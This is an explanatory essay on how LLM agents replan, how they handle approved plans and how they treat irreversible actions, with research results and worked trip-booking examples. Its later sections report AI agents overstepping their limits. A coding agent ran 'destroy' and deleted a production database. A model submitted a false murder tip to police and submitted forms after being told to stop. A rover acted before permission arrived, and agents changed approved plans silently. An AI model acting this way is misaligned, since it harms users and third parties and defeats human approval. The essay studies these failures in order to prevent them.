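Suppose an agent has finished step a, and steps b, c, d, e and f remain. After an observation, it switches to b, c, g, e. Three of the five remaining steps survive. The agent has dropped two steps (d and f) and added one (g), so the distance between the plans is 3. If the new four-step plan shared nothing with the old one, the agent would have dropped five steps and added four, for a distance of 9.

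The measure ignores the order of steps. The plan b, e, c, g is as far from the old plan as b, c, g, e, even if e is a purchase and c is the check that should come before it. The distance also depends on how the plan describes its steps. If the trip plan gives exact dates, moving the trip by a week changes the hotel, ticket and email steps, which gives a distance of 6. If the plan only lists "reserve a hotel for the trip", the same decision may not change the written steps at all, which would give a distance of 0.

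### Repairing a plan or writing a new one

Fox and colleagues built a repair method on top of LPG, an existing planning program, and compared it with planning from scratch. The repaired plans were more stable and often took less computation to find. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites this result as a reason to prefer repair in settings such as warehouses and military operations, where several agents carry out parts of one plan and may disrupt each other. Repair tends to be faster in practice, but in the worst case it takes as much computation as writing a new plan.

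*Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (2022) introduced the first repair method guaranteed to find the plan closest to the old one. It rewrites the planning problem so that keeping an old step carries no penalty, while adding or dropping a step carries a penalty of one. An ordinary planner that minimizes the total penalty then finds the plan with the fewest added or dropped steps.

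However, the plan closest to the old one can be a bad one. In the earlier flight example, the best trip cost $430: a $200 flight to the city airport, a $10 train and two hotel nights. Suppose the $200 seats sell out before the agent buys one, and the only seat left on that flight costs $900. The closest repair is to buy that seat and keep everything else, which has a distance of 2 and a total cost of $1,130. Planning again leads to the $510 trip through the outlying airport, which changes the flight, the transfer and the hotel, so its distance is 6. The repair avoids four changes but costs $620 more. That is worthwhile only if each change would cause more than $155 of trouble, which is unlikely unless other people have arranged things around the old plan.

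A language model that rewrites a whole plan to fix one step may also change other steps. A developer can prevent this by storing the steps separately and letting the model replace only the ones that the observation affects.

### Commitment as a way to think less

Philosophers argued for keeping plans stable before anyone measured the effects. Bratman (1987) treated intentions as parts of larger, incomplete plans that help people organise their activities over time and with one another. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) describes how such a plan guides thought. For example, deciding to fly on Tuesday raises the question of which flight to take and rules out conflicting options, such as a meeting at home that day. The paper lists consistency, coherence between means and ends, and stability over time among the norms that a rational planner follows.

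*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a design for artificial agents with limited time to think. A major role of plans in this design is to limit how much further reasoning the agent has to do. The agent filters out options that conflict with what it has already decided, but an override lets it reconsider if a conflicting option looks important enough.

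For example, a trip agent that has settled on Tuesday would ignore a slightly cheaper flight on Thursday, but a calendar clash would trigger the override. The override check has to be easy to compute, like comparing two dates in one line of code. If the agent must plan a full Thursday trip to learn whether Thursday is worth considering, the filter saves no work.

An agent that filters its options will sometimes miss a better one. Whether the effort it saves makes up for this depends on how often good new options appear and how much effort it takes to consider them. Researchers set out to measure this in a simulation.

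### Bold and cautious agents

The simulation was Tileworld, which Pollack and Ringuette described in *Introducing the Tileworld* in 1990. A simulated robot earns points by moving tiles across a grid into holes. The holes appear and disappear as the robot works, at a rate the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best reasoning strategy to depend heavily on features of the environment such as this rate.

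*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before they reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better, because bold ones kept pursuing goals that no longer existed.

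*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* (Pollack, 1994) repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to manage its fuel and build stockpiles. It tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every speed, although the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest speeds. As the world sped up, the most committed agent's advantage grew and then shrank.

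Pollack explains the curve by two opposing effects. In a faster world, more new options appear and there is less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them saves more time. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. Her cautious agents never performed best, unlike Kinny and Georgeff's, perhaps because the two studies used different versions of filtering and different tasks. She also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment made no difference.

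In Tileworld, the main penalty for reconsidering is that the world changes while the agent thinks. Zheng and colleagues' agents, which had to rescue objects while a fire spread, faced the same penalty. A booking website mostly stays the same while an agent thinks, so the agent loses tokens and a few seconds. If that were the only penalty, language model agents should reconsider much more often than Tileworld robots.

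### When a new plan is worth writing

There is another cost, the instability that Paglieri and colleagues blame for the backtracking of agents that replan at every step. In their analysis of when to replan, they define the planning advantage as the expected gain from replacing the old plan $p_{t-1}$ with a newly written plan $p_t$:

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

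Here $c_t$ is the agent's history so far, and $V$ is the reward it can expect from this point if it has the given plan. The average runs over all the plans the model might write. The agent should replan when the advantage exceeds

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two terms cover the computation and the waiting time. The third covers the instability, which the researchers model as

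$$C_{\text{noise}} = k \cdot f \cdot (1 - \bar{Q})$$

where $f$ is how often the agent replans, $\bar{Q}$ is the average quality of its plans on a scale up to 1, and $k$ is a constant. If every plan is perfect, the term is zero. This makes sense, because the first step of a perfect plan always brings the agent closer to the goal, even if the next plan takes another route.

If the trip agent's flight search returns the flights it expected, a new plan has almost no advantage over the old one. After the calendar clash, a new plan saves at least the full price of a useless ticket. Between such surprises, a plan gradually loses value as the situation changes, which Paglieri and colleagues call plan drift. Detailed plans drift faster than abstract ones. For example, the clash rules out a plan to take the 9:40 flight on Tuesday but not a plan to find a suitable week for the trip.

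The agent never calculates any of these terms. They only help to explain why intermediate frequencies worked best in the experiments.

### How often to replan

The table shows the researchers' results in Crafter. The first three rows are for Llama-3.3-70B, which followed a fixed schedule without training for the task. The other rows are for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, after different kinds of training.

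| Agent | When it planned | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, prompted | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, prompted | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, prompted | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, imitation | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation | Own choice | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning | Own choice | 0.210 | 10,819 |
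| 8B, both | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, both | Own choice | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the gain. In the graph search, agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so some planning made movement steadier.

Paglieri and colleagues consider the advantage of intermediate frequencies a consistent trend, but the other models they tested fit it less well. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B did worse in Crafter the more often it planned. In the graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best when it never planned or planned every 16 steps, which usually meant once at the start. The researchers suspect that the search was too easy for the model to need plans. Probably no single planning frequency suits every model and task.

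Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so the researchers trained the 8B model in two stages. They first had it imitate 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which had written a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in Crafter, where it chose when to plan.

Both stages were necessary. With reinforcement learning alone, the agent that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned. With both, it earned slightly more reward than the best 70B agent and wrote 85% fewer tokens, which is the more impressive result.

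However, the experiment doesn't isolate the value of good timing, because it compares each trained agent with one that never plans. The researchers did not train an 8B agent to plan every four steps, and such an agent might have done equally well. In a further test, they penalised the agent for each token it spent on planning. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score barely changed. They suggest that the trained model had internalised much of the planning and no longer needed to write it out.

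They also used GPT-5 mini to judge what happened to the plans. After both stages of training, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16% after imitation alone. It replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as low health or a new threat, up from 35%. It neither finished the remaining plans, roughly two in five, within 15 steps nor had a good reason to drop them, though some may have needed more steps.

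### Replanning on live websites

A game like Crafter has fixed rules, whereas a website may lack the filter or menu that a plan relies on. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) studied replanning on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. The agent first writes a list of subgoals and tries to achieve each one by clicking and typing, while another model call checks whether it has succeeded. If a subgoal keeps failing, the agent judges whether it can still save the plan, and either continues from the last completed subgoal or writes a new plan. Each agent could replan once.

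The researchers compared the plans with subgoals based on expert annotations. The agents wrote plans either in plain English or in PDDL, a formal language for specifying what each action requires and changes. The table shows results for the main model, GPT-5-nano, in percent.

| | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps with an exact match | 60.6 | 56.1 | 67.7 | 59.0 |
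| Human steps split into several | 29.5 | 33.8 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Human steps missing | 4.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 14.5 |
| Agent steps with no human counterpart | 29.4 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |

After replanning, both kinds of plan matched the human plans less closely, but the agents completed more of their subgoals and tasks. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that exploring a site leads to plans the agent can carry out. This seems plausible, since the human plan may require a button the agent can't find, while the new plan can use a route the agent has already seen. The new plans may also leave out some steps because the agent has already completed them.

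Replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, which could raise success even if the new plan were no better. An agent that retried its old plan would be a useful comparison. The gain depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often took actions that changed nothing on the page, benefited very little.

GPT-5-nano succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks even when it followed the human plans, so better plans could have helped only to a limited extent. It mostly struggled to find the right things to click. If a subgoal fails because the agent clicked the wrong link, the plan was fine and the agent should keep it.

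### Do agents carry out the plans they declare?

So far, we have assumed that the agent follows its current plan until it decides to change it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with three open-weight models. Each model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the model carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

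Most runs failed this check. The agents kept to their plans in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, the household simulation, and in 12–25% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Rates were higher on two sets of web tasks, Mind2Web (28–45%) and WebArena (42–68%). Agents kept to longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps but 5–21% of those with six or seven.

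These figures don't show that the agents were wrong to deviate from their plans. If a plan includes searching three drawers and the vase is in the first, a sensible agent skips the other two. The program counts this as a failure to follow the plan. The measurements are also noisy. On a sample of 100 runs, the program agreed with two human judges about as well as the judges agreed with each other, but agreement was low in both cases (a kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

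A better test is whether agents succeed more often when they have to follow the plan. Oota and colleagues built programs that control which step the agent works on. One runs the original plan to the end. Another updates the remaining steps after each result. The table compares their success rates, in percent, with those of the ReAct agent, which was free to ignore its plan.

| Tasks | Model | Free to deviate | Fixed plan | Plan updated after each step |
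|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Mind2Web | Qwen3.6-35B | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Mind2Web | Gemma-4-26B | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench | Qwen3.6-35B | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
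| SWE-bench | Gemma-4-26B | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| WebArena | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| WebArena | Gemma-4-26B | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

The fixed plan beat the free agent in nine of the 12 comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. So these agents often deviated for no good reason, or at least gained little from deviating. Updating the plan after each step beat the fixed plan in seven comparisons and lost in five. It helped every model on ALFWorld, where the agent has to find objects in unknown places. DeepSeek-V4 did better with updates on all four sets, which suggests some models revise their plans better than others.

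The controlling programs may also help in other ways, such as by keeping the model's attention on one step at a time. Gemma solved only 11% of ALFWorld tasks without any plan, so its rise from 15% to over 50% looks too large to come from plan-following alone.

Oota and colleagues emphasise a larger gain, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld. It comes from a program that writes several plans, runs each separately and picks the best result. This is possible in a simulator that can be restarted, but an agent booking a trip can't buy the tickets for every plan and then keep only the best ones.

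### Changing a plan that a person has approved

If an agent changes a plan that a user has read and approved, the approval may no longer hold. Agents often change course without telling anyone, which *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls silent adaptation. In the paper's example, an analyst asks an agent to copy figures into an online form. An unexpected dialog box appears, and the agent works around it without showing what it changed or why.

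The PLOVER system keeps the plan on screen as a list the user can edit. When the agent gets stuck or the user corrects it, the system revises only the steps that have not yet run, keeps a record of the completed ones and shows the changes. The researchers ran 38 difficult tasks without human help, and 26 did not fully succeed. When they reran those 26 with a person guiding the agent, 23 improved and 17 succeeded completely, with about two interventions per task. Some might have improved on a second attempt without guidance, and the guidance came from experts, so an ordinary user might do less well.

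An agent that shows its user every change still needs a rule for which ones require fresh approval. If it asked about all of them, the user would soon start clicking "yes" without reading. Plan distance is a poor threshold for asking, as some possible changes to the trip plan show.

| What the agent does | Distance from the approved plan | Should it ask again? |
|---|---|---|
| Also searches a second flight website | 1 | No |
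| Reserves a similar refundable hotel at the same price | 2 | No, but it should tell the user |
| Sends the itinerary to an extra person | 2 | Yes |
| Skips the calendar check | 1 | Yes |
| Buys the ticket before checking the calendar | 0 | Yes |
| Finds the clash and keeps the plan | 0 | Yes |

A better rule is to judge a change by its effects. The agent should ask the user again if the new plan would cost more than the user agreed to, share information with someone new, add an action that can't be undone, or remove or delay a check the user was relying on. Extra lookups and equivalent substitutes are usually safe. The user can make this easier by approving limits along with the steps, such as a maximum price, a range of dates and a list of recipients. The agent can replan within those limits, and ordinary code can check each call against them before the call runs.

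Limits alone would miss the last row of the table, where the agent follows the approved plan exactly but the user approved it on the assumption that those days were free. A plan should therefore list its main assumptions, and the agent should ask again when an observation contradicts one, even if the plan stays the same.

The results of Oota and colleagues suggest that an agent may well depart from an approved plan if the plan is only text in its prompt, so the program that runs the calls has to enforce the approval. Oota and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a model judge's rating of a plan and whether the plan succeeded on ALFWorld, with correlations of at most 0.18. If human reviewers are no better at predicting success, approving a plan is a poor test of whether it will work, and mainly gives the user control over what the agent may do.

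## Which earlier actions can no later plan correct?

When an agent replans, it can choose only the actions it has not yet taken. Suppose the trip agent pays $400 for a non-refundable ticket and then finds the clash in the calendar. Every new plan it considers starts with the $400 already spent.

This holds in general. Let $\text{Reach}(s)$ be all the states that the agent can bring about from state $s$ with any sequence of its actions, including $s$ itself. If the environment changes only when the agent acts, and always predictably, then a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ gives

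$$\text{Reach}(s_{t+1}) \subseteq \text{Reach}(s_t)$$

Any state the agent can reach after a step from $s_t$ was already reachable from $s_t$ through that step. The set of reachable states stays the same only if the agent can get back to $s_t$. So the best reachable outcome never improves as the agent acts. Observing and replanning can help the agent find the best remaining outcome, but they can't recover one that its earlier actions have ruled out.

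### Irreversible actions and dead ends

An action is irreversible if no sequence of the agent's reversible actions leads back to the earlier state. For an action that takes a robot from $s$ to $s'$, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, write this condition as

$$s \notin \text{Reach}_{A_{\text{rev}}}(s')$$

where $A_{\text{rev}}$ is the set of reversible actions. Their robot is a simulated rover that maintains a base near the Moon's south pole. It has two irreversible actions. If it removes a power module from a unit that is switched on, it permanently damages the connector, and if it hands over cargo, the cargo locks into place. Astronauts could replace the connector, so removing the module is irreversible only relative to what the rover can do.

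The researchers call an action irreversible only if the condition holds in every state where the action is allowed. This definition works for the power module but not for Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. In an open room, the player can usually walk around a box and push it back. To push a box out of a corner, the player would have to stand inside a wall. Whether a push is reversible therefore depends on where the box ends up.

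In the Sokoban example from *PACE*, the agent chose four moves without looking, and one push too many put a box in a corner. That left it in a dead end, a state from which it can't reach the goal. If $G$ is the set of goal states, a dead end is any state $s$ with

$$\text{Reach}(s) \cap G = \varnothing$$

An irreversible action doesn't always lead to a dead end. Pushing the box into the corner is progress if the corner is one of the marked squares, and buying a non-refundable ticket is fine if the dates are right. An agent can also reach a dead end without doing anything irreversible, for instance if the last seat sells out while it is comparing prices.

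Whether a state is a dead end also depends on the goal. An agent that buys a $400 ticket for the wrong week may no longer be able to arrange the trip for under $500, but it can still arrange the trip if the user will pay for another ticket. An agent that seems stuck may not be in a dead end, since agents often fail to turn back when they could.

### How a feasible plan can leave none

Control engineers have a similar concern about receding-horizon controllers, which plan only a few steps ahead, execute the first step, and then plan again. They call a plan feasible if it respects every limit, such as a budget or a maximum temperature, over the steps it covers. A controller is recursively feasible if executing the first step of a feasible plan always leads to a state with another feasible plan. Receding-horizon control doesn't guarantee this, because a limit may become impossible to respect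 just after the plan ends.

Suppose the agent in the earlier flight example has a budget of $500, the tickets are non-refundable, and it plans only two steps ahead. It first considers the flight and the transfer, and the cheapest combination is the $120 flight to the outlying airport and the $60 coach. This fits the budget, so the agent buys the flight. When it plans again, it sees the hotel bill for the first time. The coach and three hotel nights cost $390, but the agent has only $380 left. Its first plan was feasible, but buying the flight left it with no feasible plan for the rest of the trip.

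The usual remedy is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a set of safe states, $X_f$. The engineer chooses $X_f$ so that, from any state in it, a simple fallback policy can continue without breaking a limit or leaving the set.

In the flight example, the fallback is to book the cheapest suitable hotel, so a two-step plan ends safely if the remaining money covers that hotel. The outlying flight and the coach leave $320, which doesn't cover the $330 hotel bill, so the agent rejects them. The city flight and the train leave $290, which covers the $220 hotel bill, so the agent can accept them.

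To prove that this works, suppose the agent has a feasible plan of $H$ steps that ends in $X_f$, and it executes the first step. The remaining $H-1$ steps are still feasible and end in $X_f$. The agent can add one step of the fallback policy, which keeps it in $X_f$, so it again has a feasible plan of $H$ steps. By the same argument, it will have one after every later step.

The proof holds only if every action has the predicted result. If the hotel raises its price after the agent has bought the flight, the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers therefore often leave a safety margin. The city trip costs $430, which leaves $70 for unexpected costs.

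A terminal constraint rules out a bad ending however large the saving now, whereas the end value $V$ in the receding-horizon formula lets a large enough saving outweigh it. Both need information about what happens after the horizon, so the trip agent would have to look up hotel prices before it bought a flight, even though it books the hotel last.

### Why FF-Replan did well

An agent that replans only when something goes wrong can do very well if it has no dead ends to fall into. The best-known example is FF-Replan, which won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004. The competition was for problems in which actions have uncertain results, and most entrants reasoned about the probabilities. FF-Replan ignored them. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it worked:

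1. turn the problem into one without chance, by keeping only the most likely result of each action
2. find a plan for the simplified problem with FF, a fast planning program
3. carry out the plan until an action has an unexpected result
4. simplify and plan again from the new state

The whole-plan language model agents of Otani and colleagues follow much the same rule, except that they wait for a call to fail.

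Yoon and colleagues later built a version that turns every possible result of an action into a separate action, so the planner can pick whichever result suits the plan. Neither version accounts for danger. If a car has a small chance of a flat tyre, the first version ignores the flat tyre, and the later version plans as though it could choose not to have one.

Two driving problems from the 2004 competition show how much dead ends matter. In one, the car can take either of two routes, and only one of them has spare tyres along the way. A flat tyre without a spare is a dead end. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 trials, while one competitor did so in all 30. The other problem is similar, but the driver can call for a spare at a penalty, so there are no dead ends, and both versions of FF-Replan succeeded in all 30 trials. These figures count only arrivals, not how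 often the driver called for a spare.

Yoon and colleagues also ran the later version on the nine sets of problems from the 2006 competition, which it had not entered. The table shows average success rates, in percent, for the later version and for FPG, the official winner.

| Problem sets | FF-Replan | FPG |
|---|---|---|
| Four without dead ends | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| Five with dead ends | 62.0 | 50.2 |

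FF-Replan led by 37 points on the problems without dead ends and by 12 on those with them. The two sets differ in other ways too, so dead ends may not explain the whole drop. FF-Replan still led partly because it could handle larger problems than planners that reason about probabilities. Some of the dead ends were also easy to avoid. Many of the 2006 tyre problems, for example, did not require a careful choice of route. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that FF-Replan did so well because most of the competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty.

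### When the probabilities matter

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, set out the conditions under which a planner that ignores probabilities loses important information. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), an informal summary of their work, gives three conditions. There must be more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it takes, and there must be a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially.

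A dead end is easy to avoid if the action that risks it cannot lead to the goal, because any planner would reject that action. The choice is harder when two actions can both lead to the goal but one is more likely to lead to the dead end. If no choice affects the risk of a dead end, a planner gains little from knowing the probabilities. In an ordinary block-stacking problem, for example, the agent can at worst drop a block and have to pick it up again.

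Little and Thiebaux illustrate the conditions with a climber who is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely result assumes that the climb will succeed, so it prefers climbing down, which takes fewer steps. Replanning cannot help if the climber falls and dies.

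A planner can avoid this mistake by choosing the path most likely to go exactly as planned, which in this problem is to call for help. But this rule can fail with different numbers. If each call has only a 50% chance of being heard but the climber can keep calling, someone will almost certainly hear eventually. The planner still chooses the climb, because the climb has a 60% chance of going as planned, while the path where the first call is heard has a probability of only 50%.

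To compare its options properly, a planner has to consider what it could do after each possible result. Yoon and colleagues tried this with a prototype that simulated each available action several times, continuing each simulation with FF-Replan's usual behaviour. The prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on a block-stacking problem in which blocks can explode.

Sometimes the agent can't avoid all risk of a dead end. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) describes this as common when actions can fail or resources are limited, and maximising the probability of reaching the goal as an important objective in such cases. A shorter plan may be less likely to reach the goal, as it is for the climber.

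When some actions are irreversible, an agent that follows FF-Replan's rule can do lasting damage. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* reports that a lunar rover following this rule took a hazardous action 7% of the time in 21,000 simulated trials with accurate measurements. In one mission, the rover needs permission from Earth to remove a module from a working power unit. It assumes Earth will agree and removes the module before the reply arrives. Earth refuses, but the connector is already damaged.

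### Four classes of action

An earlier action can also turn out to be wrong because the user has changed the task. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies this situation and sorts actions into four classes by what the agent can do about their effects.

| Class | What the agent can do afterwards | Example from the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing to undo, because the world has not changed | Search for flights |
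| Reversible | Undo the effect exactly | Add a calendar entry, then delete it |
| Compensable | Make up for the effect | Email the itinerary, then send a correction |
| Irreversible | Nothing, or nothing at an acceptable price | Buy a non-refundable ticket |

The name "idempotent" is misleading because a tool that fits its ordinary meaning may still be dangerous. Programmers use the word for an action that has the same effect whether it runs once or several times, and Zhai and colleagues' formula defines it the same way. Deleting a database fits this definition, since deleting it again changes nothing further. Developers should instead use the paper's stricter description in words, which requires that the action leave the world unchanged.

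An action's class can also depend on when and where the agent takes it. A hotel booking may be reversible until Friday and compensable afterwards. Moving a file is usually reversible, but in the Gemini CLI incident, each move overwrote another file. If a developer assigns each tool one permanent class, that class will sometimes be wrong.

Zhai and colleagues then state a cost principle for earlier actions that conflict with the new task:

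- An idempotent action costs nothing to correct.
- A reversible action costs whatever it takes to undo it, which is usually little.
- A compensable action has an unavoidable cost.
- An irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new task fully.

The principle follows from the definitions of the classes. The claim about irreversible actions is slightly too strong, because the class includes actions that a later plan could compensate for but that would be prohibitively expensive to compensate for. If the only other flight costs $5,000, the user can still make the trip, but it may not be worth the price.

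The researchers conclude that these costs come from the actions available to the agent and that no better planner, prompt or model can reduce them. This is true once the agent has acted, since no planner can unsend an email, but planning can greatly affect the costs before then. With the same five tools, a trip agent that buys a ticket before checking the calendar loses the fare when the dates clash, a loss it could have avoided by checking first. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps, but they count this as a change to the tools or the workflow. An agent that chooses the order of its own steps can do it by planning better.

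### Counting the costly actions

Zhai and colleagues also try to predict how many costly actions an agent will take. They define the reversibility ratio, $\rho$, as the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. According to their corollary, the expected number of actions with unavoidable costs in a run of $n$ steps is at least

$$(1-\rho)\,n$$

The paper gives no separate proof of the bound, which does not hold in general. Of the trip agent's five tools, flight search and the calendar check are idempotent and the refundable hotel reservation is reversible, so $\rho = 0.6$. For a five-step plan, the bound is therefore two actions that a later plan cannot fully correct. The bound is exact if the agent uses each tool once and the dates turn out to be wrong, because buying the ticket and sending the email both have effects that cannot be fully undone.

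Suppose the agent searches for flights 16 times and uses each of the other tools once. The corollary predicts at least eight costly actions in these 20 steps, but there are still only two. The ratio is based on the tools an agent has, not on how often it uses them.

The corollary also does not account for whether an action conflicts with the new task. If the user only adds a restaurant booking to the task, the agent has no need to correct the ticket or the email, but the bound for the five-step plan is still two.

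A correct formula needs two other quantities. Let $q$ be the share of executed steps that are compensable or irreversible, and let $c$ be the share of those steps that conflict with the new task. The expected number of costly actions is then

$$n\,q\,c$$

This equals $(1-\rho)n$ if the agent uses all its tools equally often and every compensable or irreversible action conflicts with the new task. The example with 16 searches would contradict the corollary even if we read the corollary as counting all such actions, whether or not they conflict, which would remove the need for $c$.

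The ratio can also make an agent look safer when its behavior hasn't changed. If a developer gives the trip agent ten more lookup tools that it never uses, $\rho$ rises from 0.6 to 0.87. The bound for the five-step plan falls from two costly actions to about 0.7, but the agent still buys the ticket and sends the email. To estimate the risk, the developer would need records of which tools the agent calls and how often users' changes conflict with those calls.

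Zhai and colleagues' experiments can't provide the second figure. They used simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, and varied the ratio by enabling different compensable and irreversible tools. They wrote each change of task to directly contradict a compensable action, so the experiments test how an agent handles a conflict, not how often one arises.

### A deleted database

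It isn't always clear at the time whether an action is irreversible. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted an online course platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) is a first-hand account by the person running the platform.

Grigorev was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages, but Grigorev had left this file on an old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates of them. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. He also gave the agent an archive of the old state file so that it could compare the two sets of systems.

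The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real systems. It then decided that Terraform's "destroy" command would be a simpler way to remove the duplicates. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. As with the calendar clash, no call had failed, so replanning after failures would not have helped.

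Grigorev could rebuild much of the infrastructure fairly quickly with Terraform, but Terraform could not recreate the students' work. While he waited for help from Amazon, which hosted the platform, he had to consider that the data might be gone for good. About an hour and a half after the deletion, Amazon's support staff found a backup that customers could not see. Amazon restored the database the following evening, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. The platform was offline for a day, and Grigorev now pays about 10% more for cloud services because he upgraded his support plan to get help sooner.

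Under the reachability definition, the deletion was irreversible for the agent, because nothing it could do would bring the data back. Amazon's staff could recover it, but neither Grigorev nor the agent knew that beforehand. Grigorev takes the blame for relying too much on the agent and on untested backups. The agent had advised him to keep the new project separate from the platform's infrastructure, but he declined because combining them would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

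Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* describes a similar recovery. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database, and the cloud provider, Railway, initially appeared unable to recover it or any backups. Railway later restored the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. In both cases, recovery depended on what the provider had kept, which no new plan by the agent could have replaced.

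### A false tip to the police

An agent can't take back information once someone else has received it. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, but the page did not describe a suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

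The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms. Anthropic found the false tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The tip had gone to spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

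A false tip is compensable in Zhai and colleagues' terms, because the sender can tell the police to disregard it. But a correction can't give back the time investigators have already spent on the tip, and here it came 81 days late. The harm was small because of where the tip ended up, not because of anything the agent did afterwards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and related cases as minimal, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

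In a separate evaluation, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that the model submitted forms several times anyway because it expected another confirmation page and so did not recognise that the submission was final.

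## How can an agent delay or check the actions it cannot take back?

An agent doesn't have to use the same execution depth throughout a task. It can run freely through steps it can undo and look before one it can't. Suppose each step goes wrong 5% of the time, and the eighth step buys a non-refundable $400 ticket. If the agent never looks, the chance that the purchase rests on an earlier unnoticed error is

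$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%$$

The expected loss is about $120. An accurate check just before the purchase would catch all of these errors, and a check that catches nine in ten would cut the expected loss to about $12. Checking after every step would catch errors sooner and save some wasted work, but it takes seven checks to protect the ticket purchase as well as a single check just before it.

### Guessing before some actions but not others

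Huang and colleagues turned this principle into an algorithm, asymmetric knowledge-level replanning (AKR), for their simulated lunar rover. A language model proposes the steps, and a separate program decides which of them run. The program keeps its own table of statements, which the model's claims cannot change, and marks each one true, false or undecided. At the start, the only settled facts are those that surveyors have established, such as where the equipment stands. The inventory record may be out of date, so its entries stay undecided until the rover checks them.

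After each action, the program uses sensor readings to check whether the expected effects occurred. If the readings are inconclusive, perhaps because the camera can't see the stand, the program treats the fact as undecided, even if it was settled before.

Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to work as intended. The program applies two rules:

- A reversible action may run unless the table lists one of its preconditions as false.
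- An irreversible action may run only if the table lists all of its preconditions as true.

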